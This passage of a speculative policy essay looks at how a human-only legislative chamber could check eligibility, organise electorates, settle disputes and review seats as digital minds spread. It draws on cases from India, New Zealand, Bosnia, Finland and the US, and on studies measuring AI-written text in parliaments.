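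The Supreme Court of India case *Navneet Kaur Harbhajansing Kundles v. State of Maharashtra* (2024) arose from a 2013 certificate in which an official stated that the politician Navneet Kaur Rana belonged to the Mochi caste. Several people complained that she had used forged documents, and the proceedings over their complaints continued until 2017, according to the Supreme Court. The scrutiny committee accepted her claim. She won the reserved seat of Amravati in 2019, but in 2021 the Bombay High Court reconsidered the evidence and cancelled the certificate. The Supreme Court restored it in April 2024. The committee had heard all sides in detail, and the judges held that the High Court should not have interfered, according to the order quoted by Verdictum, a legal news site. By then the certificate was more than ten years old, and Rana's five-year term was nearly over.

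If the final ruling had gone the other way, someone ineligible would have held a reserved seat for almost the whole term. A human-only chamber should therefore finish most checks before ballot papers are printed, set a short deadline for objections, and limit later court review to procedural errors and new evidence. Some cases will still come up late. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Restores Criminal Case Against An Ex-MLA* reports on a former state legislator accused of conspiring to get a false certificate for a reserved seat. A lower court had ended the prosecution early, but the Supreme Court ruled that the allegations needed a full trial.

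Indian courts have also had to decide which documents to believe. A scrutiny committee and then the Bombay High Court ruled against a medical student in Maharashtra, but the Supreme Court ordered the committee to validate his certificate. Verdictum's *Pre-Independence Documents Have Greater Probative Value In Caste Claims* explains that the judges gave particular weight to papers from before independence in 1947. Those papers predate most of the benefits that now give people a reason to lie. Birth records from before the first brain emulation would deserve similar trust in a human-only chamber, because nobody making them could have been trying to help someone claim a seat reserved for humans.

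The Supreme Court of India (2024) repeated in a separate case that college places and jobs obtained with a false certificate are void, though it can make exceptions in the interests of justice. A legislature would need a gentler rule for laws that an ineligible member helped to pass, because otherwise one forged certificate could undo years of legislation on which people had relied. The member could lose the seat while the laws stayed in force, and the chamber could vote again on any recent bill that had passed by a single vote.

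### Why most rejections could be mistakes

Rana and the medical student both won in the end. Arithmetic suggests that many people whom a screening test rejects would deserve to win.

Suppose 1,000 people claim to be eligible for human seats and 10 of them are not. Officers use a test that is right 95% of the time for both eligible and ineligible claimants. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 ineligible claimants but also rejects 49.5 of the 990 eligible ones, so 84% of the 59 rejections are mistakes.

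The share of mistakes depends heavily on how many claimants are ineligible.

| Ineligible claimants per 1,000 | Correctly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

If false claims are rare, a failed test should therefore only start an investigation. A second test with the same accuracy, given to the 59 people who failed the first, would leave about 9 correct rejections and 2.5 mistaken ones. The share of mistakes would fall from 84% to 22%, though an average of about one ineligible claimant would now get through instead of 0.5. This works only if the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. If a claimant fails because a fire destroyed the registry where their birth was recorded, searching the same registry again won't help, but a medical examination might.

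An appeal can serve as the second test if people use it. If half of the 49.5 wrongly rejected claimants gave up because they couldn't afford a lawyer, about 26 would be excluded instead of 2.5. Review should therefore be automatic and free. Mistakes would probably also affect migrants, adopted people and patients with implants more than others, because they are more likely to have unusual records or scans.

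These figures also affect who should bear the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence and who loses if there isn't enough. When only 1 claimant in 100 is ineligible, ordinary records and a signed declaration should be enough to presume that the claimant qualifies, and the state or an objector should have to show otherwise. A failed test alone isn't enough to show that a claimant is ineligible, since a person who fails it is still five times as likely to be eligible as ineligible. An objector with specific evidence, such as a record of the claimant's brain scan and upload, could fairly expect the claimant to answer it.

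The presumption would be harder to defend if false claims became common. A firm that can run emulations cheaply might submit hundreds of applications, hoping that a few succeed. If 500 of every 1,000 claimants were ineligible, about 95% of the people rejected by the same test would be ineligible, and 25 ineligible claimants would pass. The state could then ask every claimant to attend in person with a record from before the first emulation. It should first count actual false claims, because the Brazilian figures show how easily honest changes can be mistaken for widespread fraud.

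### Forged records, later changes and remote control

Some false claims would begin with a forged document. Adler and colleagues point out that AI tools can already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a supposed driving licence, so officers shouldn't rely on images claimants send in. Officers can check records directly with the registry and require claimants to attend in person. A corrupt registrar could still add a false birth to the database, but this would be harder if several institutions kept dated copies, because the registrar would have to change all of them.

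Other members would qualify on election day but stop qualifying later. Someone could submit accurate papers, pass every test in January and upload in March. The law has to specify whether members must be eligible only when they stand for election or for the whole term. If they must be eligible for the whole term, they should have to report any operation that affects their eligibility, and officers could check again once a year. The right response depends on what changed. A member whose medical implants come to exceed a limit on brain hardware could finish the term, but a member whose implant a company can now alter should not vote until the company gives up its access.

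A medical examination will expose a lifelike robot operated by a digital mind, but it is harder to detect a living human whose implant lets a distant mind direct their speech and movements. Birth records, DNA and attendance in person would all support the claim to eligibility, and a brain scan would show mostly living tissue. Of the seven tests, only device inspection is likely to reveal the problem, and only if the inspectors find the receiver and understand what it does. If the human hasn't consented, they are the victim of a serious crime, and rescuing them should come before any decision about the seat.

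A willing human wouldn't need an implant to take live instructions. In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people repeat words that someone else spoke to them through a hidden earpiece, and the people they talked to generally didn't suspect it. A chamber could prevent live control during a vote by blocking radio signals and asking members to leave their devices outside, but it couldn't prevent a member from memorising instructions beforehand.

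### When every test gives the right answer

A human whom digital sponsors raised to hold a seat in the chamber could qualify without making a false claim, because even a perfect test for human birth or a biological body would accept them.

A drafter can tell this problem from fraud by asking what officials would decide if they knew everything about the claimant. Fully informed officials would reject the 15 candidates in Oaxaca, the emulation with a false medical report and the robot, so better tests would help in those cases. They would have to accept the sponsored human, who meets the rule as written. Spending more on testing would not keep this person out, and it would produce more errors and invade more people's privacy.

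When eligibility claims can't be tested, changing the rules can still remove the incentive to make false ones. Oaxaca's 2024 guidelines require parties that substitute non-binary or gender-fluid candidates to put them in places that would otherwise go to men. A party that wants to avoid nominating women therefore gains nothing by describing a man as non-binary.

A similar rule is harder to find for the sponsored human. A ban on candidates raised for politics would exclude the children of many political families, and officials would have to judge how much parental influence to allow. A ban on candidates brought up by digital minds would punish people for something they did not choose. The legislature could instead bar digital minds and the firms that run them from paying for campaigns for human seats, and require candidates to disclose who has supported them since childhood. The sponsored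 human could still stand, but with less help. These rules would make little difference if digital citizens could vote for the human seats, since the sponsors could then supply the voters as well as the candidate.

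## Deciding who elects the members and who settles disputes

Every member of a human-only chamber could have an ordinary body and a genuine birth certificate and still be elected mainly by digital voters. Suppose a seat has a joint electorate of 100 humans and 900 digital voters, and two humans stand for it. Rosa gets 95 human votes and 300 digital ones, 395 in total. Karl gets 5 human votes and 600 digital ones, so he wins with 605. To keep the seat, Karl has to please his digital supporters and can largely ignore the human voters.

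A better eligibility test would not help, because both candidates are human. In a separate electorate, however, Rosa would beat Karl by 95 to 5. Countries that reserve seats for particular groups have tried both separate and shared electorates and argued about them for more than a century.

### India: only some may stand, but everyone votes

India reserves 84 of the 543 seats in the lower house of its parliament for the Scheduled Castes. Only members of these castes may stand for these seats, but all voters in the constituency choose between them. Indian leaders agreed on this joint electorate in September 1932, while Gandhi was fasting in prison to oppose a separate electorate for these castes.

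A month earlier the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had offered separate electorates to the Depressed Classes, as officials then called these castes. Their voters could also have voted in the general constituencies. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, welcomed the offer. Mohandas Gandhi believed it would cut them off from other Hindus, and on 20 September he began a fast that he meant to continue until Britain withdrew the separate electorates or he died. The British had promised to accept any alternative the communities agreed on, so Ambedkar came under great pressure to agree to one. Under the resulting Poona Pact, his side gave up separate electorates and got 148 reserved seats in the provincial legislatures, about twice as many as MacDonald had offered, according to *Poona Pact 1932 (B.R Ambedkar and M.K Gandhi)*, which reprints the agreement.

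Ambedkar had particularly valued the second vote, which would have given candidates for the general seats a reason to care what his community thought. But he had not always wanted separate electorates. According to an opinion piece in ThePrint, he had serious objections to them as a way of representing communities.

The pact did leave the Depressed Classes some control over who stood. For each reserved seat, their voters would first hold a primary, casting one vote each, and the top four candidates would then stand before the joint electorate. These primaries were to end after ten years.

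A primary of this kind might not have helped Rosa. If all 95 of her supporters voted for her, Karl would come second with his 5 votes, go forward and win the general election as before. To keep him out, her supporters would have to spread their votes over four candidates they liked, about 24 each, which takes a lot of organisation.

In 1947 Ambedkar used the previous year's provincial elections to argue that the system had failed. By his count, only 43 of 151 reserved seats had a primary, because the candidates were too poor to fight two elections. Where there were primaries, he found candidates who lost among Scheduled Caste voters and then won the general election. He concluded that other Hindus were choosing his community's representatives. Ambedkar had a stake in this conclusion, since his party had done very badly in those elections. But he also showed that Scheduled Caste voters were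 a small minority in most constituencies, so they could rarely have elected anyone by themselves.

The political scientist Francesca Jensenius compared reserved constituencies with similar unreserved ones over a longer period, from 1971 to 2001. She detected no difference in how much they developed or in how the Scheduled Castes fared. Her result fits Ambedkar's complaint, though it might also mean that a single state legislator of any caste has little influence on development.

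A joint electorate can give the protected group a partial veto. In 1947 S. Nagappa, a member of the assembly that wrote India's constitution, proposed that nobody should win a Scheduled Caste seat without at least 35% of the Scheduled Caste vote. He withdrew the proposal after other members opposed it. In the human-only chamber, Nagappa's rule would disqualify Karl, who has 5% of the human vote, so Rosa would win. Digital voters could still choose between any candidates whom enough humans found acceptable. Officials would need to count human and digital ballots separately, which is easy to do without revealing how anyone voted, unless one group is tiny.

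Gandhi's worry about division also applies to a chamber for humans. A candidate who needs only human votes could campaign on switching off digital citizens. Ambedkar replied to Gandhi that voting together on one day in five years could hardly unite people who lived apart the rest of the time. He was probably right about voters, but politicians think about the next election all year round, and a joint electorate gives them a reason to avoid offending either group.

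### New Zealand: only some may vote, but almost anyone may stand

New Zealand restricts who can vote for its seven Māori seats, but not who can stand for them. A person of Māori descent can join either the Māori roll or the general roll. Those on the Māori roll help elect the member for the Māori electorate where they live (Electoral Commission, *2023 Media Kit Maori Electoral Option*, 2023). They also have the same party vote as everyone else, which mostly determines how many seats each party gets.

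Until 1967, candidates for New Zealand's Māori seats had to be Māori. Section 47 of the *Electoral Act 1993* now allows any citizen who is a registered elector to stand in any electorate, unless another rule disqualifies them. A citizen with no Māori ancestors can therefore represent a Māori electorate if its voters elect them.

If a country copied this design, human voters could elect a digital mind to a human seat. That might be acceptable if the seats exist to protect people who need food and clean air, because those people may know best who will defend their interests. But it would defeat the purpose of a chamber meant to ensure that humans make certain decisions.

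A separate electorate also means checking far more people, perhaps ten million voters instead of a few hundred candidates. Even a test that was right 95% of the time would wrongly reject about half a million of them. Officials would do better to put everyone from the existing electoral register on the human roll and investigate only with specific evidence.

Moving voters to a separate roll also affects the other seats. In *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, the pollster David Farrar (2026) estimated what would have happened in November 2026 if everyone on the Māori roll had voted in the general electorates instead. The centre-right National Party would probably have lost nine of the electorates it won, and its lead of 21 percentage points in Northland would have become a deficit of 5. The estimate uses provisional results and assumes that people would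 have voted for the same parties on either roll, but the effect is large enough that some error would not eliminate it.

Human voters on a separate roll could likewise lose what influence they had over the rest of the legislature. An arrangement like MacDonald's offer of 1932 would avoid this by giving them one vote for the human seats and another for the general seats. Digital citizens could reasonably complain that humans had two votes to their one, particularly if the human seats came with a veto.

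### Bosnia: voters who can choose which group's member to elect

Bosnia and Herzegovina's presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. The Serb member comes from one half of the country, Republika Srpska, and the other two come from the Federation. Each voter in the Federation can vote for either the Bosniak member or the Croat member, whatever their ethnicity. At the 2013 census the Federation was 70.4% Bosniak and 22.4% Croat, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). If Bosniaks split evenly between the two contests, they could outvote the Croats for the Croat seat by about 35 to 22 and still fill their own.

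Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in 2022 with 227,540 votes, while the candidate of HDZ BiH, the largest Croat party, got more than 180,000. Komšić is a Croat, so he was eligible, but he owed his victories to the support of many Bosniaks, according to Federalna's *Darijana Filipović bit će jedina nova članica Predsjedništva BiH* (2026). In October 2026 far fewer Bosniaks voted this way, so Croats got the member they chose. With 96% of polling stations counted, HDZ BiH's Darijana Filipović led Slaven Kovačević, a former adviser to Komšić, by 108,952 votes to 71,429. Krešić (2026) reports in *Čović proglasio pobjedu Filipović i zahvalio Bošnjacima što nisu presudili* that the leader of HDZ BiH thanked Bosniaks for not deciding the result this time.

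Kovačević had already challenged the system in court. The European Court of Human Rights first considered it in 2009, in *Sejdić and Finci*. A Roma man and a Jewish man brought that case because they could not stand for the presidency or sit in the House of Peoples, a second chamber of five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. The judges accepted that these rules had helped to end a war, but found no sufficient reason to keep excluding everyone else, since the country could share power in less drastic ways. Bosnia had still not changed the rules when the court returned to them in 2025.

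Kovačević complained as a voter, not as a candidate, a distinction that Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the court, also emphasises. He said rules about ethnicity and territory had stopped him from voting for the candidates he wanted. A panel of seven judges ruled for him by six votes to one in 2023. In June 2025 the Grand Chamber, a larger panel of the same court, dismissed the case. It held that Kovačević had not shown that the rules harmed him personally and was instead trying to change the constitution for everyone.

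The Grand Chamber also held that the applicant had abused the right to apply to the court, by 16 votes to 1 according to a reply in Verfassungsblog (2025). He had made unfounded accusations against the court's then president, and the judges considered the information about his ethnicity on a city council website deceptive. In an earlier Verfassungsblog article (2025), Joseph Marko, one of his lawyers, asked whether second chambers would now escape strict scrutiny. The ruling leaves that unclear because the Grand Chamber never decided whether the Bosnian system was fair to voters.

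An augmented citizen barred from a human-only chamber would be in a similar position to the two men in the 2009 case. A legislature in Europe would need to show why it could not protect humans without a complete ban. A digital citizen who could not vote for the human seats would be in a position closer to Kovačević's and would have to show personal harm. The European Convention on Human Rights protects "everyone", and no court has had to decide whether that includes a digital mind.

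| Seats | Who may stand | Who may vote |
|---|---|---|
| India's Scheduled Caste seats | Members of the Scheduled Castes | Every voter in the constituency |
| New Zealand's Māori electorates | Any registered elector who is a citizen | People of Māori descent who choose the Māori roll |
| The Croat seat in Bosnia's presidency | People who declare that they are Croats | Any voter in the Federation who prefers this contest to the Bosniak one |

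None of the three restricts both candidates and voters to the protected group. A legislature that wants humans to make certain decisions on behalf of humans would have to restrict both. Ambedkar suggested a way to decide when restricting both is justified. He thought a minority should choose between joint and separate electorates. He expected a large minority to prefer a joint electorate, where it could influence the majority, and a small one to prefer a separate electorate. He thought a majority had no right to demand separate electorates.

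Humans could not claim a separate electorate by Ambedkar's standard while they made up 90% of voters. But if they waited until their share fell to 10%, they would need the digital majority's permission to create one. A law passed early could start with a joint electorate and switch to a separate one when digital citizens reached, say, a third of all voters.

### Party nominations and campaign money

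Even a separate electorate can choose only from the names on the ballot, and parties usually decide which names appear. The political scientist Christophe Jaffrelot has argued that India's system let parties run by the upper castes co-opt Dalits (as many members of the Scheduled Castes call themselves) by nominating them. *Poona Pact Indian National Congress and the descriptive and substantive representation* summarises his view that parties could do this even where local Dalits preferred someone else. The members they chose were Dalits, unlike people who win seats with false caste certificates.

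Suppose a party has 5,000 human members and 45,000 digital ones, and all of them vote on its candidates for the human seats. If rival parties have a similar mix of members, human voters will choose between candidates whom digital members have approved. A legislator who disobeys the party could also lose its nomination at the next election. The law could require parties to let only their human members select candidates for human seats. It could also let independents stand with a few hundred human signatures, so that someone who falls out with a party has another way onto the ballot.

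Campaign finance is harder to control because digital supporters can give work instead of money. New Zealand excludes free labour from candidates' declared advertising expenses, which makes sense when volunteers are humans with limited time. Ten thousand digital volunteers could write a different leaflet for every voter overnight and answer questions until polling day. If the law treated them as persons, their work would be excluded too. A legislature would need to put a price on digital labour and count it as a donation.

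It might go further and ban digital citizens from funding campaigns for human seats. The United States bans foreign nationals from spending money on its elections, and its Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2012. But digital citizens, unlike foreigners, would be part of the political community and would live under the human chamber's decisions to pass or block laws. A better argument for the ban is that digital citizens could still spend freely on campaigns for the rest of the legislature.

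Candidates would then need another source of money. Seattle sends each resident four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. If a country gave similar vouchers to human voters only, candidates for human seats would have to raise money from the people they hoped to represent. Some voters would sell their vouchers or give them to whichever candidate an AI recommended, but a sponsor would have to win over thousands of people instead of writing one cheque.

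### Who decides whether someone qualifies

When officials and a claimant disagree about whether the claimant counts as human, the protected group might settle the dispute itself, as the Sámi in Finland do in the first instance. The Sámi, an Indigenous people, elect their own parliament to look after their language and culture. Under the 1995 law, voters had to consider themselves Sámi and also meet an objective criterion, such as having a grandparent whose first language was Sámi. The Sámi Parliament's electoral board decided who met these conditions, but people it rejected could eventually appeal to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court.

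In 2015 the court ordered the board to add 93 people to the electoral roll. The court considered each person's circumstances as a whole, including how strongly they identified as Sámi, and admitted some who met none of the objective criteria. The president of the Sámi Parliament and other Sámi complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2019 the committee found that Finland had violated their right to take part in public life, read together with their rights as a minority. A state that can add voters to a minority's electoral roll against the minority's wishes can gradually change whom the roll represents.

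Finland took six years to change the law. Its 2025 reform dropped the criterion of descent from people listed as Lapps in old land and tax registers, and gave more weight to language. It also created an independent board to hear appeals before they can reach the Supreme Administrative Court.

Humans could use the Sámi argument if they were a small minority in a country where most judges were digital. The argument would be much weaker while humans still ran the courts and the government, because the group deciding who belonged would also hold most of the power. Human voters would also have a motive to reject emulations, since each person added to the electoral roll reduces the weight of the existing voters' votes.

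Letting the chamber judge its own members' eligibility is common but risky. Suppose 51 members of a 100-seat chamber could declare opponents with implants ineligible. If they removed 24 of the other 49 members, they would have more than two-thirds of the remaining votes, which in many countries is enough to amend the constitution.

The US constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its members' qualifications. In 1967 the House of Representatives refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell Jr., whom New York voters had re-elected, after an inquiry found that he had misused public funds. Powell sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case, *Powell v. McCormack*, in 1969, after the term had ended. It ruled that the House could exclude an elected member only for failing to meet the constitution's requirements of age, citizenship and residence, all of which Powell met.

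The judges left open whether a court could intervene if the House wrongly found, for example, that a member was under 25. In a human-only chamber, the same gap might leave members free to declare that someone did not meet the existing requirement to be human, even though they could not invent a new rule to exclude people they disliked.

Courts are more independent, but a vague law leaves them much to decide. A Scottish law of 2018 set a target for women to make up half the non-executive members of public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted transgender women with a gender recognition certificate as women, and the campaign group For Women Scotland challenged it. The case depended on Britain's Equality Act 2010, which defines a woman as "a female of any age" without specifying whether a certificate can make someone female.

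In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act refers to biological sex. The judges argued partly that other parts of the act, such as the protections for pregnancy, would make no sense on any other reading. The ruling affected many services unrelated to public boards. Critics objected that people had obtained certificates expecting the law to recognise their gender "for all purposes", in the words of an earlier act.

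A judge might interpret "human" in the same way. If the chamber's founding law gave members parental leave and a medical allowance, that would suggest its drafters had biological bodies in mind. A clause that let members attend permanently by video might suggest the opposite. Neither kind of clause would be a good basis for deciding whether an uploaded citizen could keep their seat. The legislature should state whether the word covers emulations and, for augmented people, which facts matter.

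With a clear definition, most disputes would be about facts, such as who can alter an implant, and a small tribunal could decide them. The human members might choose two of its judges and the rest of the legislature two more, and both sides would agree on a fifth to chair it. A doctor and an engineer would advise the judges. A claimant who thought the tribunal had misread the law could appeal to an ordinary court. This resembles Finland's new system more than America's, and it would at least stop 51 members from deciding which of their opponents can sit.

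### Reviewing the seats as the human population shrinks

Reserved seats tend to outlast their expiry dates. India's constitution originally set its reserved seats to expire after ten years, but Parliament has extended them seven times, and they now run until January 2030. Politicians who let them lapse would anger a large group of voters, so a deadline alone doesn't guarantee a serious review.

The protected group may also have no say in the review. In November 2026 David Seymour, who leads New Zealand's ACT party, said it might push for a binding referendum on abolishing the Māori seats, and suggested holding it in November 2027 (News Wire, *ACT may push for a referendum on scrapping New Zealand’s Māori seats*, 2026). If all electors could vote, most of them would not be Māori. The seats still matter to the people who use them. *Te Pāti Māori holds five seats despite turmoil, as Greens surge*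 (Rātana, 2026) reports preliminary results with Te Pāti Māori ahead in five of the seven electorates, although Labour won most of the party votes there.

Under the Poona Pact, reserved seats would last until the communities agreed to change them. Ambedkar later objected that there was no safe way to find out what the Scheduled Castes wanted, and proposed that nobody reopen the question for 25 years. A human-only chamber could combine these ideas by holding a review every 25 years and requiring a majority of human voters, as well as a majority of the legislature, to approve any change. Human voters could then keep the seats for as long as they liked, which is reasonable when there are millions of human voters.

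Letting only biological humans elect the chamber becomes less reasonable if almost everyone uploads. A country might have 90 million digital citizens and only 1,000 biological humans, who still elect a 100-member chamber that can veto any law. Each member would have 10 electors, so 6 votes would win a seat and 306 people could elect a majority of 51. To block a new tax, a company could make all 306 rich for less than the tax would cost it.

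Britain had seats like this until 1832. Old Sarum, an almost deserted hill in Wiltshire, had fewer than a dozen voters but sent two members to Parliament, both in effect chosen by its owner. If 1,000 people had their own chamber with a veto, they could stop the other 90 million from passing anything. Ambedkar thought separate electorates for a minority were harmless because a minority could never govern the majority, but he was thinking of a minority's share of a single legislature.

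New Zealand's law prevents this with a formula that divides the Māori electoral population, including children, by the average population of a South Island general electorate and rounds to the nearest whole number of seats. According to The Spinoff's *How many Maori seats should there be in parliament*, the current targets are 70,037 people for each South Island electorate and 74,367 for each Māori one. The seven Māori electorates therefore contain about 520,600 people, and dividing by 70,037 gives 7.43, which rounds down to seven. About 4,700 more people would create an eighth seat. If the Māori electoral population fell below about 35,000, half the South Island figure, there would be no Māori seats.

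This formula would take away humans' last seats when the remaining humans were most vulnerable. Ambedkar wanted small minorities to have more seats than their share of the population, so that the majority could not simply overwhelm them. A legislature could follow him on seats but reduce the chamber's powers as the human share of citizens fell. For example, the chamber might lose its general veto when humans fell below 5% of citizens but keep a veto over laws on food, air, water and medical treatment. Below 1%, it might only be able to delay those laws for a year, as Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills.

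The thresholds are arbitrary, and humans would have to agree to them while they still had enough votes to refuse. They might prefer that to defending an absolute veto later, when there were only 1,000 voters and their 90 million neighbours were impatient with it.

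## How much human legislators already depend on AI

Even if all of a chamber's members and voters are human, some seats may be human only in name, because a member might let an AI adviser decide how to vote. It is hard to find out how often this happens, since legislators can consult a chatbot in private. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, which covers Germany and Switzerland, focuses on government officials, partly because transparency rules reveal more about them than about politicians. But speeches, statements and motions are public, so researchers have measured how much of that text AI seems to have written.

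### AI text in British and Swedish documents

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish AI-written parliamentary text from human writing. They started with 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish documents from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Google's Gemini summarised each document and then wrote a new one from the summary, except that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the new versions for half of the British texts. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points and asks for a full text.

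The program gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. If a word appears c₁ times in the AI texts and c₀ times in the human ones, its starting weight is (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀). A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new paragraph, the program adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the paragraph AI-written if the total is zero or more.

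A single word rarely decides the result. "United Kingdom" points towards AI and "UK" towards a human author, but replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" in an AI-written paragraph only lowered its total from 13.6 to 8.8.

In a test on paragraphs it hadn't seen before, the program correctly classified about 95% of the British ones and 97% of the Swedish ones. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written British paragraphs. Each paragraph in a document is another chance for a false alarm, so when Suvanto and colleagues analysed recent documents, they ignored short paragraphs and any whose total was close to zero.

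They classified 4,209 British documents from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish motions from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They did this twice for each document, once paragraph by paragraph and once as a whole.

| Year | Documents with at least one flagged paragraph | Documents flagged as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 0.3% |
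| 2025 | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| 2026 (to April) | 15.5% | 2.1% |

Most of the 3.5% figure for 2022 is probably error, so the more than fourfold rise to 15.5% in 2026 is not a reliable measure of how much AI use grew. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so people wrote nearly all of that year's documents without it. In 2021, when almost nobody outside the field used such tools, the program flagged 2.4%. The published rates imply about 18 flagged documents in 2021 and 27 in 2022, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

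The 2026 figure needs the same correction. If the program wrongly flags between 2.4% and 3.5% of human documents and never misses an AI paragraph, about 12% or 13% of the 2026 documents contain one. The true share may be higher, because the program misses some. Suvanto and colleagues got one AI-written passage past it by asking Gemini to make the text sound more human, although the result was much shorter. The rates also imply only about 330 British documents in the first four months of 2026, so a few busy drafters could have changed the figure noticeably.

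Both universities' press releases overstate how reliable the evidence is. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that 243 of the roughly 4,200 British documents contained AI-assisted content. At the 2021 error rate, the detection program would have flagged nearly 100 documents even if nobody had used AI. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports only one mistake when the researchers tested the method on documents from before ChatGPT. The program made one mistake per country when it classified whole documents, but it made more when it looked for single paragraphs.

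The Swedish results are stronger. The share of motions flagged as a whole rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26, and false alarms can't explain much of that rise. The share with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. The Swedish motions are also better evidence about ordinary legislators, who write them to propose policies. The British documents are written statements, which are ministerial announcements that civil servants usually draft. None of the documents in either country included a disclosure of AI use.

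### AI text in speeches

For an analysis published in September 2026, The Economist ran speeches of more than 100 words from several parliaments through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members of Canada's House of Commons said in late 2025, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press. This was the second-highest rate in the comparison, which included Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Smith (2026) reports in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that the rate was about the same in Australia and around 10% in the British House of Commons.

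Smith, who covers the Canadian parliament, thinks the Canadian figure seems high. AI detectors make mistakes, and many Canadian MPs recite talking points from their leaders' offices or speeches written by civil servants. Such formulaic prose might look like a chatbot's. But Smith also finds it plausible that the people who write those scripts have started using AI.

A smaller test in Wales suggests that Pangram wrongly flags fewer than 1% of ordinary political speeches. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, ran 600 extracts from debates in the Welsh parliament through Pangram. Half were from before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of those. It flagged 43 of the 300 later extracts, or 14%. The rate was 1% in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. Allen did not choose the extracts to represent all debate, and could test only speeches in English.

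Testing Pangram on old speeches can't show whether it mistakes newer human writing habits for AI. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. The LessWrong post *how does congressmember use ai* tracks how often speeches to the US Congress use words that AI overuses, but cautions that a rise in those words doesn't prove that members used AI.

The Economist's method also leaves out short contributions, which members are more likely to improvise, so AI's share of everything said in the Canadian chamber could be lower than 20%. Comparisons between countries are difficult too, because AI has more chances to supply the words in a parliament where members read from scripts.

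### Why AI-written words do not show AI-made decisions

Two Canadian MPs have used AI for tasks other than deciding how to vote. Luc Berthold, a Conservative, told The Canadian Press that he uses AI for research and would probably keep an AI-written sentence if it was really good. His colleague Scott Reid asked an AI which rule a heckler was breaking so that he could report the breach to the clerk.

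Politicians have long read out other people's words. Allen points out that before ChatGPT many Welsh members simply read what a busy researcher had printed for them. If a party has already told its members how to vote, the result may be the same whether a researcher or a chatbot writes the speech.

AI can even write a law while legislators still decide whether it passes. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters. ChatGPT had written it for one of the council's members, Ramiro Rosário. The other councillors didn't know this, but they could still read the text and reject it. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* argues in favour of this kind of help but says Rosário should have told them before the vote.

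A human-only chamber would worry more about members who let AI decide their votes than about members who let it write their speeches. A member who votes as a chatbot advises leaves no text for a detector to examine, so the share of speeches written by AI doesn't show how many members let it make their decisions.

Some politicians ask AI for advice as well as text. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he quite often used AI tools for a second opinion. He could compare the answer with his own view, so he wasn't deferring to the AI. A legislator who had no time to form a view couldn't make that comparison.

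AI may also be leaving legislators with less time. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, describes a surge of messages to the British Parliament now that chatbots have made it easy to write to an MP. An office that can't read all its messages might have an AI sort and summarise them. The MP would still decide how to vote, but would rely on the AI to know what constituents wanted.

### Candidates who promised to follow a platform

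The two Colombians who stood for Indigenous seats on behalf of the AI character Gaitana promised to defer to a digital platform. Carlos Redondo stood for the Senate, and Rincón, a sociologist from the Emberá Katío people, stood for the House of Representatives. Lozada and Chandran report in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia* that the two would have used the platform to seek consensus on all legislative matters.

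Misión de Observación Electoral's *Inscripción de Candidaturas* (2025), a guide by Colombian election observers, describes a candidate as a citizen exercising political rights who has been nominated by a party, a group of citizens or, in exceptional cases, an organisation such as an Indigenous one. Redondo and Rincón met this requirement, but the ballot showed them as "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The law ensured that a human would hold the seat, but it did not stop the candidates from promising to let something else decide how to use it.

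It is less clear what the people in the seats would have deferred to. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Gaitana would have turned a 200-page bill into a few simple pictures with the key facts before members of the community voted on it. Natalia Aase, a co-founder, told Acosta that Gaitana was not a generative AI like ChatGPT and only organised what its users contributed. She said at least 100 people would have to approve each decision. But she also said that the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to defer on everything.

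On all these accounts, humans would have made the final choice. The software could still have influenced them through which facts it showed. Suppose a bill gave villages more money for fishing boats on page 3 and took away their control of the coast on page 140. If the pictures left out page 140, a majority might approve a bill it would otherwise have rejected.

Some of the users may not have been Indigenous. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a consultation of the Zenú community, but Acosta reports that Colombian citizens could subscribe through a link. If enough non-Indigenous people had joined, they could have controlled an Indigenous seat without any AI making a decision.

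Gaitana lost, so it is hard to know how the arrangement would have worked. The project claimed more than 10,000 users but got fewer than 3,000 votes.

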